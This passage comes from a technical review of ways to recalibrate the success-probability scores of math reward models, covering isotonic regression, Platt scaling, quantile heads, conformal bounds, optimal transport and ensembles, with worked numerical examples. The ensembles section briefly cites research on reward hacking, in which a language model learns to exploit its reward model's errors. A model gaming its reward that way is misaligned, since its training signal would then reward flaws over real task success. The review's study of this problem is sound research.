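where $r_i$ is a score and $y_i$ its success rate. The only condition is that $g$ never decreases. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function exactly. It sorts the partial solutions by score, treats each success rate as a block of its own, and merges neighbouring blocks whenever a later block has a lower average than the one before it. On the eight partial solutions it works as follows:

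1. The success rates, in order of score, are 0, 0.25, 0.125, 0.375, 0.50, 0.125, 0.50 and 0.75.
2. The third rate, 0.125, is lower than the second, 0.25. We merge the two into a block with their mean, 0.1875. This is above the first rate, 0, so the order is now correct up to this point.
3. The fourth and fifth rates, 0.375 and 0.50, continue to rise and need no change.
4. The sixth rate, 0.125, is lower than the fifth. Merging them gives 0.3125, which is now lower than the fourth rate, 0.375. We therefore merge all three into a block with mean 0.333.
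5. The last two rates, 0.50 and 0.75, are in order.

The fitted curve is a staircase with the values 0, 0.19, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.75. Its Brier score on the calibration set is 0.010.

Histogram binning is a simpler method that divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the mean success rate in its bin. The table compares all four methods on the same eight partial solutions, with ten bins for histogram binning.

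| Score | Success rate | Temperature, T = 7.4 | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
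| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.078 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Histogram binning can reverse the ranking of scores. For example, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50, while a score of 0.99 becomes 0.46. It also gives no corrected value for scores in empty bins, such as the one from 0.6 to 0.7. Equal-width bins work poorly for PRMs because many scores fall into the top bin and receive the same correction.

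On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression always has a Brier score at least as low as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope, because it finds the curve with the lowest Brier score among all those that never fall, and their curves never fall either. For the same reason, it does at least as well as a constant forecast or the uncorrected scores. This isn't guaranteed on new data. The estimated noise floor for the eight partial solutions is about 0.024. The isotonic fit's 0.010 is well below the floor and Platt scaling's 0.019 is slightly below it, so both have probably fitted some of the noise in the rollouts.

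### Ties and small calibration sets

Each step of the staircase gives a range of original scores the same corrected score. In the example, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 all become 0.33, so a system that picks the solution with the highest corrected score can no longer choose between them. These ties matter most among the highest scores, because the system picks from those. New solutions whose original scores are above the highest in the calibration set also all get the same corrected score.

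The simplest remedy is to keep both scores. Park and colleagues did this with their quantile head, using the corrected score to set the number of samples and the original score to rank the solutions. Another option is to smooth the steps in the isotonic curve. *MLPlatt* (2026), a study of ranking models, groups the data into bins, fits the isotonic curve to the bins and draws straight lines between the fitted points. This removes the jumps, but the curve stays flat between neighbouring points with the same fitted value.

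Each value on the staircase is an average over one block, so it is unreliable if the block is small. The values at the ends are most at risk. In the example, every new score of 0.10 or less gets a forecast of exactly 0, because a single partial solution failed in all eight rollouts. If its true success probability were 0.2, all eight rollouts would still fail about one time in six.

A calibration set of partial solutions can contain much less information than its size suggests, because partial solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Park and colleagues, for example, drew 500 problems from the MATH training set. Eight ten-step solutions to each problem would give 40,000 partial solutions, but these would be much less informative than 40,000 independent cases.

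*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) recalibrated three models that predict cancer survival. Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three, while isotonic regression failed in four of five test rounds for each model, probably because of overfitting. With more data, isotonic regression's flexibility becomes an advantage. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) notes that isotonic regression has calibration guarantees that hold for any distribution of the data, which Platt scaling lacks. If the true relation between score and success doesn't follow Platt's curve, more data will not remove the resulting error.

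### Equal scores stay equal

Two partial solutions with the same score receive the same corrected score, whichever curve we fit. Suppose two kinds of partial solution are equally common and both score 0.9, but one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The best single forecast is 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because half of all continuations from these partial solutions succeed. But it differs from each kind's true probability of success by 0.4.

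In general, the best possible correction replaces each score $r$ with the average success probability at that score. The squared error that remains is

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[(g(r)-p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid r)\big],$$

the average variation in success probability among partial solutions with the same score. In terms of the decomposition of the Brier score, score-only recalibration can remove the calibration error but cannot add resolution. A strictly increasing curve leaves the resolution unchanged, and merging different scores can lower it.

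Isotonic regression requires that partial solutions with the same score have similar success probabilities. Park and colleagues' condition that all errors go in the same direction is too strict, because isotonic regression can lower high scores and raise low ones in the same fit.

PRM scores before the first step often fail this condition. Suppose we fit a curve for Llama-3.1-8B that turns every score of 0.99 or higher into 0.47, the solver's success rate on MATH500. For a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, the sampling rule then asks for

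$$\frac{\ln(1-0.99)}{\ln(1-0.47)} = 7.3,$$

which rounds up to eight samples. Nearly every problem gets eight, whether it is a routine exercise or one of the hardest in the set. That is a clear improvement on the single sample that the uncorrected scores recommend, but the number of samples hardly adapts to the problem. If the solver's true success probability is 0.1, eight samples give only a 57% chance of a correct solution. A curve fitted to the logits might do better if the small differences above 0.99 carry information about difficulty.

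### The comparison on MATH500

Park and colleagues compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which use only the PRM's score, with a quantile head, which also uses the PRM's internal representation of the text. On MATH500, the quantile head reduced calibration error more than any of the three score-only methods. It also performed best when they repeated the comparison with two other PRMs, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B and ReasonEval-7B.

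The paper shows the results of the three score-only methods only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely. It gives exact values for the quantile head, which lowers the Brier score on MATH500 from 0.241 to 0.069 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.101 to 0.082 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper also reports that the simple methods often help weaker solvers such as Llama-3.2-1B. This is expected because nearly all of the error for that solver is overestimation, and almost any method that lowers high scores will reduce it.

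The comparison supports the claim that the text contains useful information beyond the score. But it does not isolate the effect of the quantile head, because Park and colleagues also fine-tuned parts of the PRM's inner layers. A fine-tuned model with an ordinary single output might have done as well.

The advantage may also depend on how researchers train the quantile head. Ma and colleagues trained their own for the same PRM and solvers, and its Brier score for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH problems was 0.231, more than three times the value Park and colleagues report. Always predicting this solver's MATH500 success rate of 23% would give a Brier score of at most about 0.175. Isotonic regression cannot do worse than a constant forecast on the data used to fit it, so it would probably have beaten this quantile head. This assumes that the partial solutions in Ma and colleagues' data succeed about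 as often as whole attempts on MATH500.

Qiao and colleagues give exact values for all three score-only methods. Their quantile head also had a lower average Brier score (0.167) than isotonic regression (0.237), the best of the three. However, they tested on different benchmarks from the data used for fitting.

### Recalibrating outcome reward models

All four methods also work with an ORM's 0/1 labels, and Platt scaling then becomes an ordinary logistic regression of correctness on the logit. How much correction an ORM needs depends on its training.

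If they trained it with cross-entropy on correct and incorrect solutions, its score is an estimate of a probability. Training pushes the score towards the share of correct solutions among those that look alike to the model. But that share depends on the mix of solutions in the training data. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the training solutions were correct and a new solver gets only $\pi'$ right. If correct solutions look the same as before, and so do incorrect ones, Bayes' rule says that every logit should move by the same amount:

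$$b = \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the share of correct answers drops from 50% to 10%, $b$ is −2.20, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.92. This correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of $b$, and temperature scaling cannot reproduce it. It requires only an estimate of the new solver's success rate, which a modest sample of checked answers can provide. Its underlying assumption is doubtful, though, because a weak solver's mistakes may be easier to spot than a strong solver's, in which case the slope has to change too.

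Many reward models instead learn from pairs, in which one solution is better than the other. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns the two raw scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ into the probability that the first solution is the better one:

$$\Pr(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

When a reward model is trained on pairs of solutions, only the difference between their scores affects the loss. Raw scores of 2 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one give a 0.95 probability that the correct one is preferred, and so do scores of 12 and 9. Applying the logistic function to each score separately would give 0.88 and 0.27 for the first pair, but values above 0.999 for both solutions in the second. Temperature scaling can't correct this arbitrary zero point because it keeps zero where it is, so both solutions in the second pair would stay above 0.5. Platt scaling can move the zero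 point, and isotonic regression needs only the order of the scores.

Both solutions in a pair also usually answer the same problem. Training therefore allows a different offset for each problem, since adding 5 to every score on one problem and subtracting 3 on another changes none of the differences within pairs. Problems on which the solver gets every answer right, or every answer wrong, provide no correct–incorrect pairs. The model may still learn something about a problem's difficulty from its text, but the loss does not require it. A single curve for all problems can correct only the average offset, so recalibration is likely to work less well for a model trained on pairs than for an ORM trained with cross-entropy.

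*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested an outcome-level verifier outside mathematics, scoring each answer by the fraction of its checkable claims that passed verification. On 484 held-out items, of which 81% were correct, the raw score had an ECE of 0.111 and was too high on average. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.060 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. The raw score was already informative, with a Brier score of 0.121 against about 0.154 for a constant forecast of 0.81, and Platt scaling made a modest further improvement to 0.111. Most answers had few checkable claims, so the score took only a few distinct values and many answers had to share the same forecast.

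## What does a quantile head add?

A quantile head gives a PRM several outputs instead of one, each estimating a different quantile of the success probability. Among partial solutions that the PRM represents similarly, about 10% should have a success probability below the 10% quantile, and half should have one below the median. The median can serve as the forecast and the 10% quantile as a cautious lower estimate. Because the head uses the PRM's internal representation of the problem and the steps, it can give different forecasts to two partial solutions with the same original score. Recalibration that uses only the score must give them the same forecast.

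### The pinball loss

Developers train a quantile head with the pinball loss, the basis of quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. For a quantile level $\tau$, an output $c$ and a label $y$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(c, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-c) & \text{if } y \ge c, \\ (1-\tau)\,(c-y) & \text{if } y < c. \end{cases}$$

If the output at the 10% level is 0.5 and the success rate turns out to be 0.875, the output is too low by 0.375 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.0375. If the rate is 0.125, the output is too high by the same amount and the loss is 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.3375. The loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an equal underestimate, so training pushes this output down. At the 90% level, the underestimate has the larger loss by the same factor, and at the 50% level the two losses are equal.

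An invented example shows what value each output settles at. Suppose the PRM cannot distinguish 20 partial solutions whose success rates vary, so it has to give them all the same output. One has a success rate of 0.125, three have 0.25, four have 0.5, seven have 0.75, four have 0.875 and one has 1. The table shows the average loss for several possible outputs.

| Output | 10% level | 50% level | 90% level |
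|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.253 | 0.456 |
| 0.25 | **0.044** | 0.197 | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | **0.097** | 0.049 |
| 0.875 | 0.226 | 0.128 | **0.031** |
| 1 | 0.332 | 0.184 | 0.037 |

The best outputs are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.875, which are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the 20 rates. This holds in general. Let $F$ be the share of labels below the output, and raise the output by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Each label above the output now costs $\tau\varepsilon$ less, and each label below it costs $(1-\tau)\varepsilon$ more. The average loss changes by

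$$\big[(1-\tau)F - \tau(1-F)\big]\,\varepsilon = (F-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

Let $F$ be the share of labels below the output. As the output increases, the loss falls while $F$ is less than $\tau$ and rises once $F$ is greater. The loss is therefore lowest where $F$ reaches $\tau$, which is the $\tau$-quantile.

The mean of the 20 rates, 0.63, is the forecast that minimizes squared error. The median is 0.12 higher because a few low rates pull the mean down. ECE compares forecasts with mean success rates, so a head that had learned the median perfectly would still have an ECE of 0.12 on this group. Its Brier score would be 0.076, compared with 0.062 for a forecast of 0.63.

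### How Park and colleagues trained the head

Park and colleagues trained the head on their calibration set of 500 MATH problems, with eight solutions to each problem and eight rollouts from every partial solution. They say a typical solution has 20 or more steps. At 20 steps per solution, the set contains 80,000 partial solutions and requires 640,000 rollouts.

The original PRM computes its score from the difference between the "good" and "bad" logits, and its last layer has one set of weights for each. Park and colleagues subtracted the "bad" weights from the "good" ones, used the result as the initial weights for each of three new outputs, and applied the logistic function to each output. Before training, a partial solution with an original score of 0.95 therefore gets 0.95 for all three quantiles. Training with the average pinball loss at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels then makes the outputs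 differ.

Park and colleagues write in their introduction that they train only this new layer, but according to their appendix, they also train small added parts inside the PRM using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. At rank 2, which they used, a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix needs 16,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. They applied LoRA to the output head and, in every fourth layer, to the query and value matrices, which govern how the model combines information from different parts of the text. Because these additions change the PRM's internal representation, fine-tuning can bring out features of the text that affect success but had little influence on the original score.

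### Results on MATH500

The table compares the original scores with the medians from the new head, on problems outside the calibration set.

| Solver | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after | Average calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.237 | 0.188 |
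| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.109 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.113 |

The Brier score falls for every solver, by 71% for Llama-3.2-1B but by only 18% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. All six recalibrated scores are well below the worst score a constant forecast could get, which is about 0.175 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.211 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. A constant forecast would score that badly only if each partial solution either always succeeded or always failed, so the comparison is encouraging but doesn't establish how informative the forecasts are about individual cases. Rollout noise explains little of the remaining error. If partial solutions by Llama-3.2-1B succeed about as often as its whole attempts, the noise contributes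 at most 0.022 of the remaining 0.069.

Park and colleagues describe the errors after recalibration as roughly centred on zero, but overestimates make up between 61% and 84% of the squared error. This is partly because the median is used as the forecast. In the example with 20 partial solutions, overestimates account for 92% of the median's squared error, even though the head minimises its loss exactly.

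The reported average calibration error rose for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B, which can happen if the forecasts in sparsely filled bins get worse. However, the "before" columns give identical values for ECE and average calibration error in every row. The two measures agree when every occupied bin holds the same number of forecasts or has the same calibration gap, and neither is plausible for all six solvers. On AIME, they differ widely for the same uncorrected PRM. A copying mistake seems the most likely explanation. If the average calibration errors are wrong, we can't tell whether that measure rose or fell for any solver. The improvements in ECE are unreliable if the mistake is in the ECE values instead. The Brier scores are unaffected. Park and colleagues have released their code and calibration data, so someone could repeat the calculation.

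### Is it the loss or the text?

The quantile head differs from isotonic regression in both its loss and its access to the text, so either difference could explain its better results. Park and colleagues did not test the same LoRA fine-tuning with a single output and squared error, which would separate the two effects.

In theory, the text is the more likely explanation. Predicting the mean success rate minimises both expected squared error and expected cross-entropy on soft labels, and it also gives the lowest expected Brier score. Predicting the median minimises expected pinball loss at the 50% level, but its expected Brier score can at best equal the mean's. With the same text and enough data, an ordinary output should therefore do at least as well as the median. Pinball loss might still have a practical advantage, for instance if it is less sensitive to a few extreme labels during training,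 but only an experiment could show that. It does add estimates of the 10% and 90% quantiles, which a single output doesn't provide.

Park and colleagues' results with other PRMs fit this interpretation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was poorly calibrated at first, but after fine-tuning it was better calibrated than Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B and ReasonEval-7B. There is little reason to expect this order from fitting a curve to the scores. The order makes more sense if the Qwen model's internal representation contains more information about success than its original score does.

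The extra training inside the PRM probably matters too. Ma and colleagues also used pinball loss and the PRM's internal representation, but they left the PRM unchanged and trained only one linear layer with 11 quantile outputs. On MATH problems this lowered the Brier score by an average of 25% over the six solvers, compared with 40% for Park and colleagues' version. The two groups used different test data, so the gap is only suggestive.

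### From a 10% quantile to a lower bound

The 10% quantile is an estimate, and it can be wrong like any other output. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to turn it into a lower bound with a guarantee. Park and colleagues restate a 2019 theorem by Romano, Patterson and Candès, in a one-sided form that works as follows:

1. Split the calibration set into two parts at random, and train the quantile head on the first.
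2. For each of the $n$ partial solutions in the second part, subtract the observed success rate from the predicted quantile. A positive difference means the prediction was too high to be a lower bound.
3. Choose the share of failures to allow, $\alpha$. Sort the differences and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, counting from the smallest.
4. Subtract this value from the predicted quantile of each new partial solution.

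With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 90. If the 90th difference is 0.15, a predicted quantile of 0.55 becomes a lower bound of 0.40. If the new partial solution comes from the same source as the other 99, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% probability that it is no larger than the 90th of the others, in which case the success rate is at or above the bound. The guarantee holds even for a useless head, but the bounds will then be too low to help.

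Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile without the subtraction and accept that the success rate may fall below it in more than 10% of cases. They call the actual share $\tilde\beta$. They show that a sampling rule with a target of $C$ finds a correct solution with a probability of at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, if the number of samples is unlimited and the system always recognises a correct solution. For $C = 0.99$, this guaranteed probability is 0.89 if $\tilde\beta$ is 0.1, but only 0.59 if $\tilde\beta$ is 0.4. They report neither $\tilde\beta$ nor how often the success rate fell below the predicted 10% quantile on the test problems, which would be the most direct check of the head's lowest output.

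The theorem also assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing their joint distribution. A new solver or a new source of problems breaks this assumption. Even with the same solver and source, many partial solutions come from the same problem and tend to succeed or fail together. If a random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the calibration set, the differences in step 2 come from problems the head has already trained on, and the correction is too small. Splitting by problem, as Ma and colleagues did for their training, avoids this leak. Using one partial solution from each held-out problem would restore exchangeability with a new problem.

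Conformal prediction guarantees only that a bound holds at the stated rate on average over cases, although Park and colleagues write their result as a probability given the particular partial solution, which looks like a guarantee for each case. If four in five problems were easy, a bound could hold for 90% of partial solutions overall while holding for 98% of those to easy problems and only 58% of those to hard ones. Most of the failures would then be on hard problems, where overestimates are already most common.

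### Rollout noise widens the quantiles

The head learns the quantiles of the success rate over eight rollouts, but we want the quantiles of the success probability. The success rate varies even when the probability is fixed. Suppose the PRM could infer from the text that $p$ is exactly 0.9. Eight rollouts then give eight correct answers 43% of the time, seven 38%, six 15%, and five or fewer 4%. The chance of at most five correct answers is below 10% and the chance of at most six is above 10%, so the 10% quantile of the success rate is 6/8, or 0.75.

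| Exact success probability | 10% quantile of the label | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

A perfectly trained head would give these outputs even though it has no uncertainty about $p$. More training data wouldn't narrow their spread, but more rollouts for each partial solution would. At $p = 0.9$, the 10% quantile rises to 0.81 with 16 rollouts and to 0.84 with 64.

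For a lower estimate, this error is usually safe because it makes the system more cautious than necessary. A sampling rule with a 99% target would draw four samples at 0.75, where two are enough at 0.9. The 90% quantile errs in the opposite direction. The noise also makes the width of the range hard to interpret, because a wide range can mean that the PRM is uncertain about the partial solution or that the labels came from few rollouts.

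Qiao and colleagues describe a loss that keeps the two apart. One of their baselines, BetaPRM, predicts the two parameters $a$ and $b$ of a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, for the success probability itself. Its main training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of observing $K$ correct answers in $N$ rollouts,

$$\Pr(K \mid N) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K+a,\; N-K+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

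where $B$ is the beta function. This formula already contains the scatter of the rollouts, so the predicted distribution has to cover only the remaining uncertainty. If $p$ were exactly 0.9 for all partial solutions of a recognisable kind, the best-fitting distribution would shrink towards the single value 0.9. The central forecast didn't benefit in Qiao and colleagues' tests, where BetaPRM had an average Brier score of 0.225 against 0.209 for a PRM with ordinary cross-entropy training. A quantile head could use the same idea if it predicted a distribution for $p$ and learned from counts instead of rates.

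### Why finished solutions are different

An ORM's labels are 0 or 1, and pinball loss works badly with them. Suppose that 70% of the finished solutions that look alike to the ORM are correct. At the 50% level, an output of $c$ has an average loss of

$$0.5\,\big[0.7(1-c) + 0.3c\big] = 0.35 - 0.2c.$$

This is a straight line that falls until $c = 1$, so training pushes the output to 1 and the output no longer reflects the 70%. In general, the best output at level $\tau$ is 1 if the share of correct solutions is above $1-\tau$, and 0 if it is below. A head with the 10%, 50% and 90% levels outputs 0, 1 and 1 for a share of 0.7, and the same for any share between 0.5 and 0.9. Park and colleagues therefore call the uncertainty that remains in a partial solution crucial for their approach.

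A quantile head with many levels avoids the problem indirectly. The share of levels at which it outputs 1 equals the success probability, so averaging the outputs recovers that probability. An ordinary output trained with cross-entropy learns the probability directly, which makes it the obvious choice for an ORM.

Partial solutions near the end of an attempt come close to this situation, because the solver has made most of its mistakes by then and nearly all rollouts from one point end the same way. If 60% of a group of similar partial solutions always succeed and 40% always fail, predicting the median of 1 gives a Brier score of 0.40, while predicting the mean of 0.6 gives 0.24. This is a second reason to expect the median to overestimate success somewhat, particularly for solvers that succeed more often than not.

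### Quantiles that cross

Pinball loss scores each level separately, so the predicted 60% quantile can be lower than the 50% quantile. When this happens, the two quantiles cross, and the outputs no longer describe a possible distribution. Ma and colleagues show their own 11-level quantile baseline crossing on a problem for R1-Qwen-7B. Park and colleagues use three levels that are far apart, which should make crossing rarer.

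Crossing has a very cheap remedy, which is to sort the outputs. Suppose the lower level $\tau_1$ has the output $u$ and the higher level $\tau_2$ has a smaller output $v$. Exchanging them lowers the sum of the two pinball losses by

$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(u - v),$$

whatever the label turns out to be. Sorting can therefore only improve the total loss.

A quantile head's levels are also fixed before training. Getting a 25% quantile from Park and colleagues' head would require retraining it or interpolating between its 10% and 50% outputs. Ma and colleagues aim to solve both problems by learning the whole quantile function.

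### Conditional optimal transport

Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, where moving a value costs the squared distance. Take the scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and the success rates 0.125, 0.5 and 0.75. Matching them in order costs 0.861. Swapping the first two matches raises the cost to 0.898. For single numbers the cheapest plan always keeps the order, so it sends the lowest value to the lowest and the median to the median. If $F$ gives the rank of a value in the first distribution, as a share between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is the quantile function of the second, the plan is

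$$T(x) = Q(F(x)).$$

Learning the plan therefore amounts to learning the quantile function.

In conditional optimal transport, the plan also depends on a context. Ma and colleagues used a small network to compress the PRM's internal representation of the partial solution, which has thousands of numbers, into the context $h$. The main network computes a function $g(x, h)$ that is convex in $x$, so its slope never decreases as $x$ grows. This slope is the transport plan, $T(x, h) = \partial g / \partial x$. The quantiles therefore can't cross, and one can read off the quantile at any level. Training also involves a second network of the same kind, with an opposing objective. The PRM stays unchanged.

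The forecast is the average of the quantiles over all levels, while quantile regression again uses the median. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH problems.

| Solver | Brier: uncorrected | Quantile regression | Optimal transport | ECE: uncorrected | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.352 | 0.231 | 0.073 | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
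| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.323 | 0.217 | 0.201 | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.140 | 0.283 | 0.048 | 0.131 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.194 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.031 |

Optimal transport has a lower Brier score than quantile regression for five of the six solvers and a slightly higher one for R1-Llama-8B. Quantile regression has a much lower ECE for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. It also has a lower positive Brier score for both R1 solvers, so it overestimates those two less.

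Optimal transport is less reliable with other PRMs. With ReasonEval-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B as the solver, it raised the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216, while quantile regression left the score almost unchanged at 0.142. With Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, optimal transport had a higher Brier score than the uncorrected PRM for Qwen-2.5-1.5B (0.213 against 0.167) and R1-Qwen-7B (0.166 against 0.144). Across all 18 combinations of PRM and solver, its Brier score was higher than the uncorrected PRM's in three and higher than quantile regression's in five. Ma and colleagues observe that their method inherits the weaknesses of the underlying PRM and cannot recover useful estimates from unreliable signals.

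They also report the pinball loss averaged over 11 levels, which tests the whole predicted distribution instead of one central forecast. On MATH problems, optimal transport had a lower loss than quantile regression in all 18 combinations, with 0.061 against 0.177 in the most favourable case. This is the paper's best evidence that optimal transport describes uncertainty better than quantile regression.

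However, the baseline looks undertrained, since a constant forecast would probably beat it for Llama-3.2-1B. With Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, the baseline had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected PRM for four of the six solvers, whereas Park and colleagues found that their own quantile head improved this PRM too. We therefore learn little from optimal transport beating this baseline about how it would compare with their fine-tuned version.

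The results under the heading MATH500 include problems used in training. Ma and colleagues trained on 80% of the 500 problems in Park and colleagues' calibration set and used the other 20% to decide when to stop. They then computed the calibration measures on all 500, arguing that calibration is a property of the learned function as well as of its performance on new data. Quantile regression was also tested on its training problems, but a more flexible method usually gains more from this. Two networks with their own settings for each solver can fit the noise in the training labels more closely than one linear layer can.

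The choice of problems may also partly explain why Ma and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.352 for the uncorrected PRM on Llama-3.2-1B, while Park and colleagues report 0.241. It can't be the whole explanation, because their scores differ even more on AIME, where they appear to have used the same data. We can't tell from the reported scores whether optimal transport (0.073) or the fine-tuned quantile head (0.069) forecasts better until someone tests both on the same new problems, with the same weighting of partial solutions.

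## Do ensembles give better-calibrated estimates than one model?

An ensemble scores the same partial solution with several models and combines the scores, usually by averaging them. The members can be separate models or several output heads on one model, which take far less compute. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members but leaves the errors they share. Much of a reward model's overestimation is probably shared, because members trained on the same labels learn the same solver's success rates.

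### What averaging removes

Let $M$ members give a partial solution the scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$, with mean $\bar r$, and let $p$ be the success probability. Then

$$(\bar r - p)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r_m - p)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r_m - \bar r)^2.$$

The squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average, and the improvement grows as the members disagree more. Krogh and Vedelsby applied this identity to neural networks in 1994.

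In an invented example, five ensemble members were trained on rollouts from a strong solver, which succeeds from a certain partial solution with probability 0.90. The weak solver now in use succeeds from the same point with probability 0.40. The members' scores are 0.82, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.88.

| | Strong solver, p = 0.90 | Weak solver, p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the members | 0.0026 | 0.2326 |
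| Variance among the members | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.0004 | 0.2304 |

Averaging removes about 85% of the error for the strong solver but 1% for the weak solver, where a hundred more members trained on the same labels would hardly help. The spread of the scores for the weak solver doesn't reveal the remaining error either. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so even the mean minus two standard deviations is 0.79, almost twice the true value.

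Separately developed PRMs would share fewer errors, but Park and colleagues found overestimation in all three PRMs they tested. Earlier work tested ensembles against reward hacking, where a language model learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that ensembles reduce the problem, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that some of it remains because the members make similar errors.

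### Calibrated members can have an underconfident mean

Averaging can also damage good calibration. Suppose success depends on whether the problem is easy and whether the solver has set it up well. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Member A detects only whether the problem is easy, and member B detects only whether the setup is good.

| Easy problem? | Good setup? | Success probability | A | B | Mean |
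|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both members, A and B, are perfectly calibrated. Of the partial solutions that A scores 0.7, for example, half succeed with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, which averages 0.7. The mean of the two scores is not calibrated. The cases it scores 0.7 succeed 90% of the time, and its ECE is 0.10. Yet its Brier score against the true probabilities is 0.02, half that of either member. The mean carries more information than A or B alone, but it stays too close to 0.5 because averaging doesn't add up two independent pieces of evidence.

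*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a formula for the size of this effect. The error implied by the mean's own probabilities exceeds its actual error by twice the average variance between the members. In the table, the mean's implied Brier score against 0/1 outcomes is 0.23 and its actual score is 0.19, a gap of 0.04 that matches the formula. The paper credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with observing the effect for yes/no outcomes.

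Experiments with image classifiers support this. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) averaged the predictions of 30 separately trained networks and found that the averages were consistently less confident than the individual predictions. This typically harmed calibration when the networks were already calibrated or underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if the confidence of every member and of the ensemble matches its accuracy, the ensemble is no more accurate than the average member. So if combining calibrated members improves accuracy, the ensemble must be miscalibrated until someone recalibrates it.

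The correction has to come after the averaging, even if each member has already been recalibrated. In the table, temperature scaling with $T = 0.39$ turns 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1. An ensemble of PRMs will probably need Platt scaling instead, with an intercept to correct the shared overestimate and a slope to correct the underconfidence.

### Twenty heads with learned weights

Qiao and colleagues replace the plain mean with a weighted one. Their method, BayesianPRM, puts 20 small heads on one model, InternVL3-8B. If $z$ is the model's internal representation of the partial solution, head $m$ gives the score

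$$r_m = \sigma\big(g_m(z) + 10\, f_m(z)\big),$$

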